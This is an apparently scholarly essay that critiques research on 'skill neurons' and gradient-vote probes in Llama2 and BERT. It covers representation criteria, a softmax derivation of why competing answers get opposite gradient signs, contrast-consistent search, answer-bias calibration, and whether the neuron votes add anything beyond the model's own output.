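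Zhao and colleagues ranked all the neurons by how well they indicated the correct answer, then had groups of 64 vote on it. Accuracy fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than guessing. The researchers conclude that skill neurons are widespread and can substitute for one another. The gradients of nearly all neurons may instead reflect one shared quantity, such as how the later layers treat the two answer tokens on that question. Even if other neurons can replace a neuron in the vote, they may not be able to replace it in the model's computation.

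### Information, use and misrepresentation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned several of these intuitions into tests. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
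- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The criteria apply to a neuron's pattern of activations across many inputs, because if it outputs 3 on one question, we learn nothing from that until we know what it outputs on others.

A successful probe is enough to show Information. To show Use, researchers must make the property harder to read while leaving other properties roughly unchanged, and the model's output must then get worse in an expected way. In Harding's example, a model has to continue "the man with the children". If researchers remove information about singular and plural, the model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switches to "was" and "were", the intervention has probably disturbed something else. The neuron that always raises "yes" fails for the same reason.

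Misrepresentation can explain a model's errors. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The reason may be that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers can edit the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports the explanation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches the three criteria with probe success, worse performance when the information is removed, and better performance when it is corrected. It finds preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features.

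Harding also distinguishes two uses for a probe. It can model how later layers read the information, or it can help researchers find where to look. No later layer counts the signs of 16 gradients, so a majority vote can hardly model how later layers read the information, and at best it identifies neurons worth testing.

Yetman accepts much of this but objects to two parts. One is that Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman wants it to explain behaviour across many situations. A map of Toronto should help its owner get between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to one shopping centre. Yetman requires that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can use that information, that using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. This standard is harder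 for skill neurons to meet than Harding's. A neuron that tracks paraphrases only when the answers are "yes" and "no" could meet Harding's standard for that one task but would hardly support robust behaviour.

The other objection, to the misrepresentation criterion, is that accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. Someone who consistently reads an accurate map upside down will get lost, and someone who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. Yetman therefore drops the criterion. That seems fair as philosophy, but the test is still useful, because if correcting a neuron fixes the model's mistakes, it is hard to argue that the neuron was irrelevant.

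Misrepresentation also raises the question of what a neuron represents. If a neuron correctly indicates whether two sentences mean the same thing for 80% of pairs, it might represent sameness of meaning and be wrong about the rest, or it might represent something simpler, such as whether a name has moved, and never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces this worry to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. The paper argues that the answer depends partly on the parts of the system that use the representation.

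Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that a simple account with a few errors may explain more than a complicated one with none. They would check whether the simple account predicts behaviour on new kinds of input. They also warn that causal tests can become trivial, citing a recent theorem that, under mild assumptions, researchers can find any algorithm in any network that solves the task if they can map the algorithm's steps onto the network in any way they like. Testing single neurons leaves little of that freedom, though researchers can still choose among hundreds of thousands of them. Geiger and colleagues don't expect networks, in general, to represent things in single neurons.

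Interventions can also mislead by making a model appear to use information that it ordinarily ignores. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction in activation space that combines a component that correlates with a property but doesn't affect the output with a normally dormant component that can affect it. Changing the activations along this direction can push the dormant component to unusual values and produce the predicted answer.

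### When readable information is enough

Some purposes may not require all this. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish representations that carry information, those that hold useful information in a usable form, and those the system uses. They don't treat the last kind as superior, because different projects need different things. An engineer adapting a trained network to a new task needs the right information in an accessible form, whether or not the original network used it. Similarly, brain activity that reflects an intended movement without driving any muscle could be ideal for controlling a robotic arm.

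*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of carrying it. Someone who just wants to know the temperature can use the rock, if it is reliable enough. Likewise, an operator monitoring a model for false statements needs a probe that detects them accurately, and may not care how the model produced them. The probe may even work better if it includes information the model doesn't use. If the 30-point gap on paraphrases is real, it comes from information that didn't reach the model's answer, and a monitor restricted to what the model uses might miss that information.

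This is a good argument, but it removes only the fourth premise. A monitor still has to work on new data without relying on a shortcut, and it has to provide information that the operator couldn't get from the model's own answer probabilities. There is also some reason to expect a probe to stay reliable if the model uses the neuron it reads. Further training that breaks that neuron's link to the question is likely to harm the model's performance, so training is more likely to preserve the link than it would be for an unused neuron. Baker and colleagues mention a related finding in macaques, where the brain activity that works for controlling a device seems to come largely from patterns the animals already use.

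Barez and colleagues take the strict view that probing alone generally gives no understanding one can act on, and so doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network produces its outputs. This undervalues probes as monitoring tools, since an operator can act on a reliable warning. But they are right about editing a model. As Huang and colleagues note, changing a neuron will not change the model's behaviour if the model doesn't use what the neuron encodes.

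## Why competing answers get opposite signs

When raising a neuron's activation makes "yes" more probable on a paraphrase question, it nearly always makes "no" less probable. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients for the two words had opposite signs in 97.21% of neurons on PAWS, and that the correlation between the two sets of gradients was −0.9996. They give this as the reason a simple majority vote works.

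Most of this result follows from the softmax and would hold whatever the neurons encoded. It is therefore weak evidence that the model organises its knowledge so that nearly every neuron helps to tell the two answers apart.

### What the softmax does to two answers

Zhao and colleagues measured this pattern, but the derivation here is not theirs. It needs only the softmax formula and one new quantity, c(t), which is the change in the logit of token t when the neuron's activation rises by 1. This change includes the neuron's indirect effects through later layers, so the argument applies to neurons in any layer.

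Suppose the activation rises by a tiny amount δ. The logit of t changes by c(t)δ, which multiplies exp(z(t)) by about 1 + c(t)δ. The denominator of the softmax also changes, by a factor of about 1 + c̄δ, where

c̄ = Σₛ p(s) c(s)

is the average change in logit over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Dividing the first factor by the second shows that p(t) grows by a factor of about 1 + (c(t) − c̄)δ. The neuron gradient for token t is therefore

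dp(t)/da = p(t) × (c(t) − c̄)

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes the same two steps, subtracting a probability-weighted average and then rescaling by the token's own probability.

A token becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the average. The gradients for all the tokens add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

Now suppose "yes" and "no" hold all the probability between them. Then c̄ is an average of just two numbers, c(yes) and c(no), and must lie between them. One of the two is above the average and the other below it, which gives the gradients opposite signs. Putting c̄ into the formula gives

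dp(yes)/da = p(yes) × p(no) × (c(yes) − c(no))

and the gradient for "no" is the same number with a minus sign. The signs can fail to be opposite only if the neuron changes both logits by exactly the same amount, and then both gradients are zero.

Real models give some probability to other tokens, and the amount matters. The table shows a hypothetical neuron that adds 0.03 to the logit of "yes", 0.01 to the logit of "no", and nothing to any other logit. The two answers together have 98% of the probability on prompt A but only 5% on prompt B, perhaps because the model is about to start a full sentence.

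| Token | Change in logit | Probability on A | Gradient on A | Probability on B | Gradient on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | +0.03 | 0.60 | +0.00492 | 0.03 | +0.00087 |
| "no" | +0.01 | 0.38 | −0.00448 | 0.02 | +0.00018 |
| all others | 0 | 0.02 | −0.00044 | 0.95 | −0.00105 |

The neuron changes the logits by the same amounts on both prompts. On prompt A the average change in logit is 0.60 × 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0218. The logit of "no" rises by less than that, so "no" becomes less probable. On prompt B the average change is 0.0011. The logits of both answers rise by more than that, so both answers become more probable and the other tokens become less probable.

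The 97.21% therefore reflects something about Llama2-7B, though not much about paraphrases. In a network with random weights, the 32,000 tokens of the vocabulary would share the probability roughly evenly. "Yes" and "no" would then hardly compete, and only about half the neurons would have opposite signs, by chance. The trained model seems to have concentrated its probability on the words requested in the prompt. But with a softmax over "yes" and "no" alone, even the random network would have opposite signs in essentially every neuron.

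The correlation measures how completely the two answers' gradients oppose each other. Any pair of gradients can be split into a shared part, which moves both answers in the same direction, and an opposed part, which moves them in opposite directions. If the two parts are unrelated across neurons, a correlation of −0.9996 means that the shared part is typically about 1.4% as large as the opposed part. The simplest explanation is that "yes" and "no" held nearly all the probability, as on prompt A. Another is that some of the probability was on other spellings, such as "Yes" and "No". If a neuron affects those spellings in the same way as their lower-case forms, the signs will still be opposite.

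Some of the other 2.79% of neurons may affect both answers almost equally. If the neuron in the table added 0.0300 to the logit of "yes" and 0.0299 to that of "no", both gradients on prompt A would be positive, at about 0.0004 and 0.0002. Rounding may explain other cases. Zhao and colleagues note that gradients in the Llama2 models typically range from one in a hundred thousand down to one in a hundred million, and that the 16-bit numbers they use have a precision of about six in a hundred million. On their factual prompts, 46% of Llama2-7B's neurons had a positive gradient for the correct token and 46% had a negative one. The other 8% had neither sign, probably because many of their gradients were rounded to zero.

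Errors in NeurGrad can't explain why competing answers get opposite signs. Whether NeurGrad reverses the sign of the derivative depends only on the sign of the neuron's activation, which is the same for both answers. The answers would therefore get opposite signs with or without the reversal, so the pattern isn't evidence that the reversal is correct.

### Logits need not disagree

The argument doesn't require the neuron to push the two logits in opposite directions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) explains that the softmax cancels any change shared by all the logits, so a token's logit can go up while its probability goes down. The paper therefore uses probabilities to test which parts of a text matter to a prediction.

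Logits are useful too. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities. Logits can reveal a component that pushes an answer down, an effect that may be invisible in the probabilities if the answer's probability was already close to zero. Probabilities help to separate changes specific to the answer tokens from changes to the whole vocabulary. The choice of measure can affect results substantially. *The Attribution Contract* ranks the words of a prompt by their influence on the same output token, and the rankings for logits and probabilities have a correlation of only 0.62.

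Logits would be a more informative test for neurons. If a neuron's effects on the logits of "yes" and "no" were unrelated, they would have opposite signs about half the time. A figure near 97% for logits would therefore be a finding about the model, because the softmax doesn't force the effects on logits to have opposite signs.

One compromise is to use the difference between the two logits. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace a model's internal values, this difference ignores components that affect both answers equally. But the guide warns that the difference can grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong one's fell. The neuron votes have the same ambiguity. Suppose a neuron lowers both logits on prompt A, "yes" by 0.01 and "no" by 0.03. Its gradients are +0.0044 and −0.0048, almost the same as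 those of the neuron in the table, so their votes are the same even though the neuron in the table raises both logits.

### Decisive, whichever answer is right

Opposite signs are useful for voting in the Polar-Probe because a neuron with the same sign for "yes" and "no" votes for both or neither. A neuron with opposite signs votes for exactly one, and which one depends only on whether raising its activation increases the logit of "yes" relative to that of "no".

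Opposite signs help a simple vote to work, as Zhao and colleagues say, but only by making each vote decisive. The 97.21% can be computed without knowing which answers are correct. If we reassigned the correct answers by coin toss, that figure would stay the same, but the vote's accuracy would fall to about 50%.

For the vote to be accurate, the sign of c(yes) − c(no) has to change with the correct answer. The model's confidence can't produce these sign changes. When the two answers hold nearly all the probability, confidence affects the gradients only through the factor p(yes) × p(no), which is always positive. This factor scales all the gradients on a question together, so it leaves every vote unchanged.

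A neuron in the last layer always writes the same vector, and no later layer can transform it. Its effect on the difference between the two logits therefore has the same sign on nearly every question, so the derivative alone would almost always favour the same answer. NeurGrad's sign can still vary because it flips when the activation changes sign. A last-layer neuron's "gradient vote" therefore depends mostly on whether its activation is above or below zero, which is close to the activation threshold of the older skill neurons.

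The factor p(yes) × p(no) also affects comparisons of gradient size. It is 0.25 when the answers are equally probable and 0.0099 when the split is 99 to 1, so the same effect on the logits can produce a gradient 25 times smaller in the second case. Zhao and colleagues report that few-shot gradients are 5.36 times larger than zero-shot ones. A change in the probabilities could produce this difference on its own, so the result doesn't show that solved examples make the neurons more influential. Moving from a 97–3 split to an 80–20 split would multiply every gradient by about 5.5 with no change in any neuron's effect on the logits.

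### More than two options

With three or more options, at least two must have gradients of the same sign (unless a gradient is exactly zero). Suppose the letters "a" to "d" are equally probable, and a neuron changes their logits by 0.05, 0.03, 0 and −0.04. The average change is 0.01, and the gradients are +0.0100, +0.0050, −0.0025 and −0.0125. If the neuron's usual polarity is positive, the Polar-Probe votes for both "a" and "b". The Magn-Probe compares the gradients with each other, so it can vote for "a" alone.

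The Polar-Probe may still identify the right answer, since other neurons will divide the options differently, but each of its votes narrows down the options less. If the derivation is right, the two probes should be about equally accurate with two options, and the Polar-Probe should be the less accurate one when there are more.

The published scores on Llama2-7B allow a rough test. In the zero-shot results, the Magn-Probe's average lead is 0.8 percentage points on the six tasks with two options and 7.5 points on the other sixteen. The lead also grows with the number of options, apart from one task, Stereoset, which tests for social stereotypes:

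| Options | Tasks | Magn-Probe's lead, zero-shot | Magn-Probe's lead, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| 3, without Stereoset | 2 | +3.7 | +1.0 |
| 3, Stereoset only | 1 | −9.6 | −21.2 |
| 4 | 9 | +6.1 | +4.8 |
| 5 | 4 | +16.9 | +6.0 |

This pattern matches the prediction, but it comes from comparing different tasks, and some groups contain very few tasks. Two of the four tasks with five options have star ratings as their options, and a third is the language-identification task with the misprinted labels. A cleaner test would use one set of questions and add wrong options one at a time.

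On the two-option tasks, the probes score almost identically with few-shot prompts but differ more with zero-shot ones. One possible reason, based on the derivation, is that without solved examples the model leaves more probability on tokens that aren't valid answers, as on prompt B. A neuron can then have the same sign for both options. Solved examples show the model which tokens to use, which should bring its probabilities closer to those on prompt A. Adding up the probabilities of the answer tokens under each type of prompt could test this conjecture.

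Shared signs may not fully explain the gap on the other sixteen tasks. Each gradient includes the factor p(t), the token's own probability, and with several options this can affect which gradient is highest. If a neuron raises the logits of all the option letters equally while most of the probability is on other tokens, its gradients are proportional to the options' probabilities. The option the model already gives the most probability then has the highest gradient. A Magn-Probe that relied on such neurons would partly reproduce the model's own answers.

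The zero-shot scores on common-sense questions seem to be an example of this. The Polar-Probe gets 34.9%, the Magn-Probe 53.8%, and the model's own answers 51.7%. Most of the Magn-Probe's lead over the Polar-Probe could come from the model's probabilities rather than from the sizes of the neurons' effects.

### The stereotype task

The Stereoset results contradict the prediction by a wide margin. The Polar-Probe scores 83.0% zero-shot and 73.0% few-shot, compared with 73.4% and 51.8% for the Magn-Probe. The test set is smaller than the others, at about 529 questions, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large.

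The model's own answers on this task are right 11.0% of the time zero-shot and 10.4% few-shot, while guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. To score that far below chance, the model must consistently pick options that the answer key counts as wrong.

The wording of the question may be the cause. McLaughlin (2020) explains in *Measuring Bias in Natural Language Models* that the original dataset offers a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an unrelated sentence. Zhao and colleagues ask for the sentence that "does not convey the stereotype", which fits two of the three. In their example, a performing artist is often up late at night, and the options are that many artists are likeable, that having children is a momentous occasion, and that anyone who performs is a diva. A sensible reader could choose either of the first two.

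If the Magn-Probe relies on the model's answer probabilities, it should lose that advantage when the model is nearly always wrong. That might explain why its lead disappears on Stereoset, but not why the Polar-Probe does so well. Avoiding the model's top-ranked option and picking one of the other two at random would give an accuracy of only about 45%.

Another possibility is that one letter is correct more often than the others, in which case a probe could score well by favouring that letter. Zhao and colleagues describe how they balanced the correct letters in their datasets, but they don't make clear whether they did this for Stereoset, which was too small for their usual 8,000 questions. Counting the correct letters in the test set would show whether it is balanced. Until someone does this, the 83.0% is weak evidence about stereotypes.

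### Opposite answers by design

A different kind of probe builds the opposition into its training. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model treats as true without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". A linear probe reads the model's internal vector for each version and outputs a probability that the version is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the sum of two terms:

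consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the confidence term pushes one of them towards zero. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" version and the average "No" vector from each "No" version, so that the probe can't just detect the added word. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that neither answer came up too often.

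Any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy these conditions, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so. To see why others can, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version makes both terms zero, even though h doesn't depend on which answer is true.

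The theorem shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training produces in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy at classifying reviews as favourable or not fell to 50%, and in many runs it perfectly separated prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed".

The demand for opposite answers, CCS's consistency term, contributes little to the probe's accuracy. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama2-7B with each term separately. On five datasets where CCS does well, the consistency term alone gave average accuracies of 60% to 70%, and the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%. They found that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions in which the model's vectors vary a lot. In data made of matched true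 and false versions, truth is often one of those directions.

When something else varies more, the probe tends to pick that up instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several related methods on politicians' statements. Most picked up the statements' political leaning even when the prompt asked about their accuracy.

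Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They used pairs of harmful and safe statements that differed only by the word "not", then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control. Consistency scores got worse in the models that had separated the original pairs well, which suggests that the probe had responded to the negation in those models and not merely to an extra word.

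Zhao and colleagues' votes have an advantage over CCS because they use labelled questions to choose which neurons vote and how to read each one. A word added at random would not help predict those labels, so the selection would not favour neurons that track the word. But it would also favour neurons that track a shortcut correlated with the correct answers.

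## Whether the vote adds anything to the model's own answer

A neuron helps the vote only if its polarity changes with the question. In the last layer, the derivative can't provide that change, because it almost always favours the same answer, which is correct for only half the questions.

Two things can still make a polarity vary. In earlier layers, the derivative can change sign because later layers use the neuron's output differently from question to question. NeurGrad, the estimate behind the votes, also reverses the derivative's sign whenever the neuron's activation is negative, and the activation changes with the question. If much of the vote's accuracy comes from this reversal, the polarities are useful largely because they reflect the sign of the activation, not just the effect of changing it.

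### The sign in the formula

Zhao and colleagues define the estimate as

NeurGrad = (dp/da) × sign(a)

where sign(a) is 1 for a positive activation and −1 for a negative one. They arrived at this by observation. Over six models, the plain derivative had an average correlation of −0.43 with the slopes they measured by shifting neurons, but the sizes of the two had a correlation of 0.96. The derivative had about the right size and often the wrong sign, and multiplying by the activation's sign corrected it.

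This shouldn't happen. Zhao and colleagues themselves explain the straight lines with a Taylor expansion, the standard approximation of a smooth function over a short distance:

p(a + δ) ≈ p(a) + (dp/da) × δ

If one adds small amounts to an activation and the response is nearly linear, the measured slope has to agree with the derivative, whatever the activation's sign. Yet in the three BERT models, the correlation between slope and derivative is about −0.9. This must come from how the experiment defines or applies the shifts, not from BERT itself.

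The simplest explanation is that the experiment moved each activation in the direction of its own sign. A shift of +1 would then raise an activation from 3 to 4 but lower one from −3 to −4. The measured slope would be the derivative times sign(a), which is NeurGrad.

The published numbers fit this well. For the standard-sized BERT, NeurGrad's average error is 0.000026, while the plain derivative's is 0.0061, more than 200 times as large. The derivative also fails where we would expect it to. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, an earlier report on the same experiments by Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, reports that activations in that model range from −0.17 to 4.83 on average, with a mean of −0.04. Most of them must therefore be negative, and reversing most of the signs gives a strongly negative correlation. Gated neurons are probably negative about half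 the time, which should bring the correlation close to zero, and in Llama2-70B it is 0.03.

Integrated gradients, the slower technique used for comparison, normally multiply by the activation, so they reverse signs in the same way. In the BERT models, their correlation with the measured slopes is 0.72 to 0.86.

All this is an inference from the results, because Zhao and colleagues say only that they alter activations within a range of −10 to 10. Checking the code that applied the shifts would settle the question. The fit is also least certain for Llama2-7B, the model that matters most here. NeurGrad's correlation with the measured slopes in that model fell from 0.98 in the first version of the paper to 0.81 in the latest.

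The first version, by Zhao and colleagues, also prints the formula with a minus sign, as do the earlier report and *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合* (趙, 江 and 吉永, 2025), the same team's paper for a Japanese conference. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. Most of BERT's activations are negative, so the minus sign would leave most derivatives unchanged, and those derivatives correlate negatively with the measured slopes. The estimate's correlation with the slopes would then be −0.99 or below, but all three papers report 0.99 or more. The misprint wouldn't affect the votes in any case, because reversing every polarity also reverses every neuron's usual polarity, so the same neurons match.

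### What a polarity would then measure

If the shifts did follow the activation's sign, a positive polarity for "yes" means that moving the activation further from zero makes "yes" more probable. Roughly speaking, what the neuron is writing at the moment favours "yes". To see this, suppose we set the activation to zero. The probability changes by about −a × (dp/da), so the neuron's present contribution to the token is

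contribution ≈ a × (dp/da)

and this has the same sign as NeurGrad. The approximation is rough for large activations, but a vote that counts signs needs only the sign to be right.

Nearly all neurons have opposite polarities for "yes" and "no", so on a given input each one pushes the model towards one answer or the other. The model's own answer comes from the full strength of these pushes and those of the attention modules. The Polar-Probe's vote counts only a few of the neurons' pushes, ignores their strength, and reverses those from neurons that usually push the wrong way. On this reading, the vote is a coarse, reweighted copy of the model's output.

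A vote that copies the model's answer can be more accurate than the answer itself. The table gives made-up contributions to the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The model answers "yes" when the total is above zero.

| Sentence pair | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
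| Different meaning | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The model answers "no" for both pairs. The four neurons vote three to one for "yes" on the first pair and three to one for "no" on the second, which is right both times. But the vote adds no information that is missing from the output. The model's total is a full point higher for the first pair, and a cut-off of −1 instead of 0 would also give two right answers.

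Now suppose "everything else" contributes −2.0 to the first pair. Both totals are then −1.5, so no cut-off can separate the pairs, but the vote still classifies both correctly. In this case the neurons hold information that the rest of the model cancels out.

In both versions of the example, the model is right half the time and the vote is right every time. We therefore can't tell from their accuracy whether the vote recovers lost information or only corrects a badly placed cut-off.

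### Where the vote beats the model

The pattern of scores gives some hints. These are the six tasks with two options, for Llama2-7B, in percent:

| Task | Own answer, zero-shot | Own answer, few-shot | Magn-Probe, few-shot | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GED, grammatical errors | 50.0 | 50.6 | 83.3 | +32.7 |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 50.0 | 52.4 | 82.1 | +29.7 |
| HaluEval, made-up statements | 49.9 | 52.0 | 77.7 | +25.7 |
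| FEVER, fact checking | 65.3 | 67.8 | 80.3 | +12.5 |
| Toxic, toxic language | 72.3 | 78.0 | 82.6 | +4.6 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.9 | −0.1 |

The gains are large where the model's own answers are close to guessing and disappear where they are nearly always right. This is partly because the gain is the vote's score minus the model's. But on the first five tasks, the vote's scores lie within six points of each other while the model's span 27 points, so the gain varies between tasks mostly because the model's own score does.

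The scores of exactly 50.0% are suspicious. Someone tossing a coin gets exactly 500 of 1,000 questions right about one time in forty. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets exactly 500 right every time, because the correct answers are balanced. Llama2-7B has this score on two tasks without solved examples, and two of Meta's newer models have it on PAWS even with solved examples:

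| Model, few-shot on PAWS | Own answer | Activation probe | Magn-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 50.0 | 84.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 88.9 | 87.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Llama2-70B | 77.9 | not tested | 84.6 |

Several of these models probably answered "yes" or "no" to everything. If so, their 50% score isn't evidence that they can't tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases, because their logits might separate the two kinds of pair perfectly but all fall on the same side of the cut-off.

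Results from the two Llama2 models support the same conclusion. Their own answers differ by more than 25 points, but their votes differ by only three. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues took the 70B model's smaller gap between vote and answer as a sign that large models are better at recalling what they know. The gap could also be smaller because the larger model's cut-off happens to be better placed.

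Over all 22 tasks, the few-shot averages are 51.0% for the model's own answers, 61.9% for the Polar-Probe and 64.1% for the Magn-Probe. More than half of the Magn-Probe's 13-point lead over the model comes from five tasks. Three are at the top of the first table, where the model is close to guessing. The others are language identification, which has misprinted option labels, and Stereoset, where the model scores far below chance. On the three main tests of factual and common-sense knowledge (MyriadLAMA, CSQA and mLAMA, a multilingual set of facts), the lead is between 1.5 and 2.8 points. If the votes drew on a lot of knowledge that the model fails to express, we might expect a larger lead on these three tests.

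### What activations add

Zhao and colleagues also ran activation probes in the style of Wang and colleagues on six tasks. On news topics with Llama2-7B, the activation probe scores 84.9%, the Magn-Probe 70.2% and the model's own answers 58.8%. On the same task with the three other models for which both probes were run, the Magn-Probe scores 0.4 to 4.2 points above the model's own answers, and the activation probe scores at least 10 points above them.

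On this task each topic keeps its letter, so activations can predict the letter from the topic without using the model's answer. The activations apparently contain much information about the topic that the gradient votes lack, as we would expect if gradient votes closely follow the output and activations don't have to.

On the common-sense and factual questions, activation probes score within three points of Magn-Probes in all four models, even though the letters change meaning with each question. To predict the correct letter, an activation has to track the letter itself, probably the one the model is about to choose. On mLAMA, the activation probe on Llama2-7B is right 62.2% of the time and the model 60.8%, so the probe seems to be mostly copying the model's answer, with a small correction.

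Zhao and colleagues suggest another explanation for the differences between tasks, which is that training saturates simple linguistic knowledge and leaves complex knowledge undertrained, which gradients capture better. But gradient votes have little advantage to explain on the common-sense and factual tasks. They beat activations by at most 2.6 points, and on Qwen2.5-7B activations are slightly ahead on both.

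### Answer bias and the missing baseline

Language models often prefer one answer regardless of the question. They may favour a common word, the answer in the last solved example, or the answer that appears most often among the examples. Zhao and colleagues show each answer once to guard against the third preference, called majority label bias, citing *Calibrate before use* (2021), by Zihao Zhao, Wallace and colleagues. Showing each answer once doesn't remove preferences with other causes.

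Correcting such a preference is called calibration. One can replace the two sentences in the prompt with a meaningless placeholder, see how strongly the model still favours "no", and subtract that from its later answers. This needs no labels. With labelled questions one can do better by fitting a small classifier to the difference between the two answer logits, D = z(yes) − z(no):

P(yes) = σ(wD + c)

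The classifier learns only two numbers, w and c. With w = 1 and c = 0, it gives the model's own answer. Changing c moves the cut-off, and a negative w reverses the answers. For a task with four options, the classifier would take all four logits and learn 20 numbers, so it would still be a tiny probe.

Zhao and colleagues compare their votes with random guessing, the model's uncorrected answers and activation probes, but not with a classifier trained on the model's answer logits. The vote learns from 6,000 labelled questions, which the uncorrected answers don't use. A classifier on the logits could learn from the same questions, and measuring the model's own answers already produces the logits. If this classifier scored about 82% on PAWS, the vote would add nothing to the model's output, but if it stayed near 55%, the neurons would clearly hold information that the answer logits have lost.

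It's hard to guess which would happen. Burns and colleagues adjusted for answer bias when they tested CCS, and CCS still beat the models' own answers by four points. Their models and tasks were different, and their probe was trained without labels, but four points is far less than 30.

### Reversing a consistent error

Without solved examples, Llama2-7B's own answers on Stereoset are right 11% of the time, while the Polar-Probe's are right 83% of the time. A classifier on the logits could also explain this strange result. If the correct option is usually the one the model ranks last, always choosing the option with the lowest probability could be right up to 89% of the time.

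A neuron whose usual polarity is negative votes for the options it is currently pushing down, so a trained vote among such neurons can reverse the model's ranking. The model may put the right answer last simply because it prefers sentences that fit the context, while the answer key often counts the unrelated sentence as correct. This is a conjecture, and an uneven distribution of correct letters is another possible explanation. Scoring the lowest-probability option on the same questions would test the conjecture directly.

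A score of 83% obtained this way would come from the model's output and the labels used to fit the probe to that output. It wouldn't be evidence that the model has knowledge about stereotypes that is missing from its output.

### Changing the answer words

The neurons that voted on paraphrases did worse when the answer words changed, and the details of that test help to explain why. One set of instructions asks for "yes" or "no", and four others ask for "a" or "b". Zhao and colleagues chose 32 neurons on one prompt, used them on another, and calculated

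robustness = (accuracy of the moved neurons − 50%) / (accuracy of neurons chosen on the new prompt − 50%)

counting negative values as zero. If neurons chosen on the new prompt score 80% and the moved ones 65%, the robustness is 0.5. It was close to 1 when only the instructions or solved examples changed, and fell sharply when the answer words did.

In the printed a/b prompts, "a" always stands for different meanings and "b" for the same meaning. The task is therefore the same except that "no" is renamed "a" and "yes" is renamed "b", so neurons that represented sameness of meaning should still have worked. The fall suggests that many of the selected neurons promote particular answer words instead.

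The measure would count the moved neurons' robustness as zero if they were reliably wrong, say 80% of the time, even though they would still carry plenty of information about the sentences. Reporting the raw accuracies would show whether this happened.

Wang and colleagues tuned soft prompts so that RoBERTa would produce random words as labels, then ranked all its neurons by how well their activations predicted the correct label. Across five random choices of label words, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.87. They concluded that skill neurons, the most predictive ones, don't just help the model to produce particular words.

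Both results can be right, because the experiments differ in several relevant ways. Wang and colleagues measured activations, which don't depend on the answer being studied, whereas a gradient is computed for a particular token. They took these measurements at the soft prompts, not at the blank where the model produces its answer, so their neurons are less likely to carry the answer word. They also retuned the prompts for each pair of label words, which could connect the same information to the new words, while Llama2-7B was tested without such retuning. Their score also treats a neuron that is always wrong as equal to one that is always right, so a neuron that switched direction with the new words would keep its rank.

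The two numbers also measure different things. A correlation over tens of thousands of neurons is weak evidence about the best 32, which could change rank while the rest of the ranking stayed the same. Wang and colleagues' result is decent evidence that activations far from the output contain some information about the task itself. It doesn't extend to gradient votes, for which the only direct test found the opposite.

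Making "a" mean "same" on half the questions and "different" on the other half could improve the a/b prompts. A neuron tied to one letter would then be useless, and only neurons that follow the meaning of the sentences, or the model's choice of letter on each question, could vote correctly.

### Why even the lowest-ranked neurons beat guessing

Llama2-7B's neurons can be divided into 5,504 groups of 64, and even the lowest-ranked groups do better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that many different neurons represent the skill and can substitute for each other.

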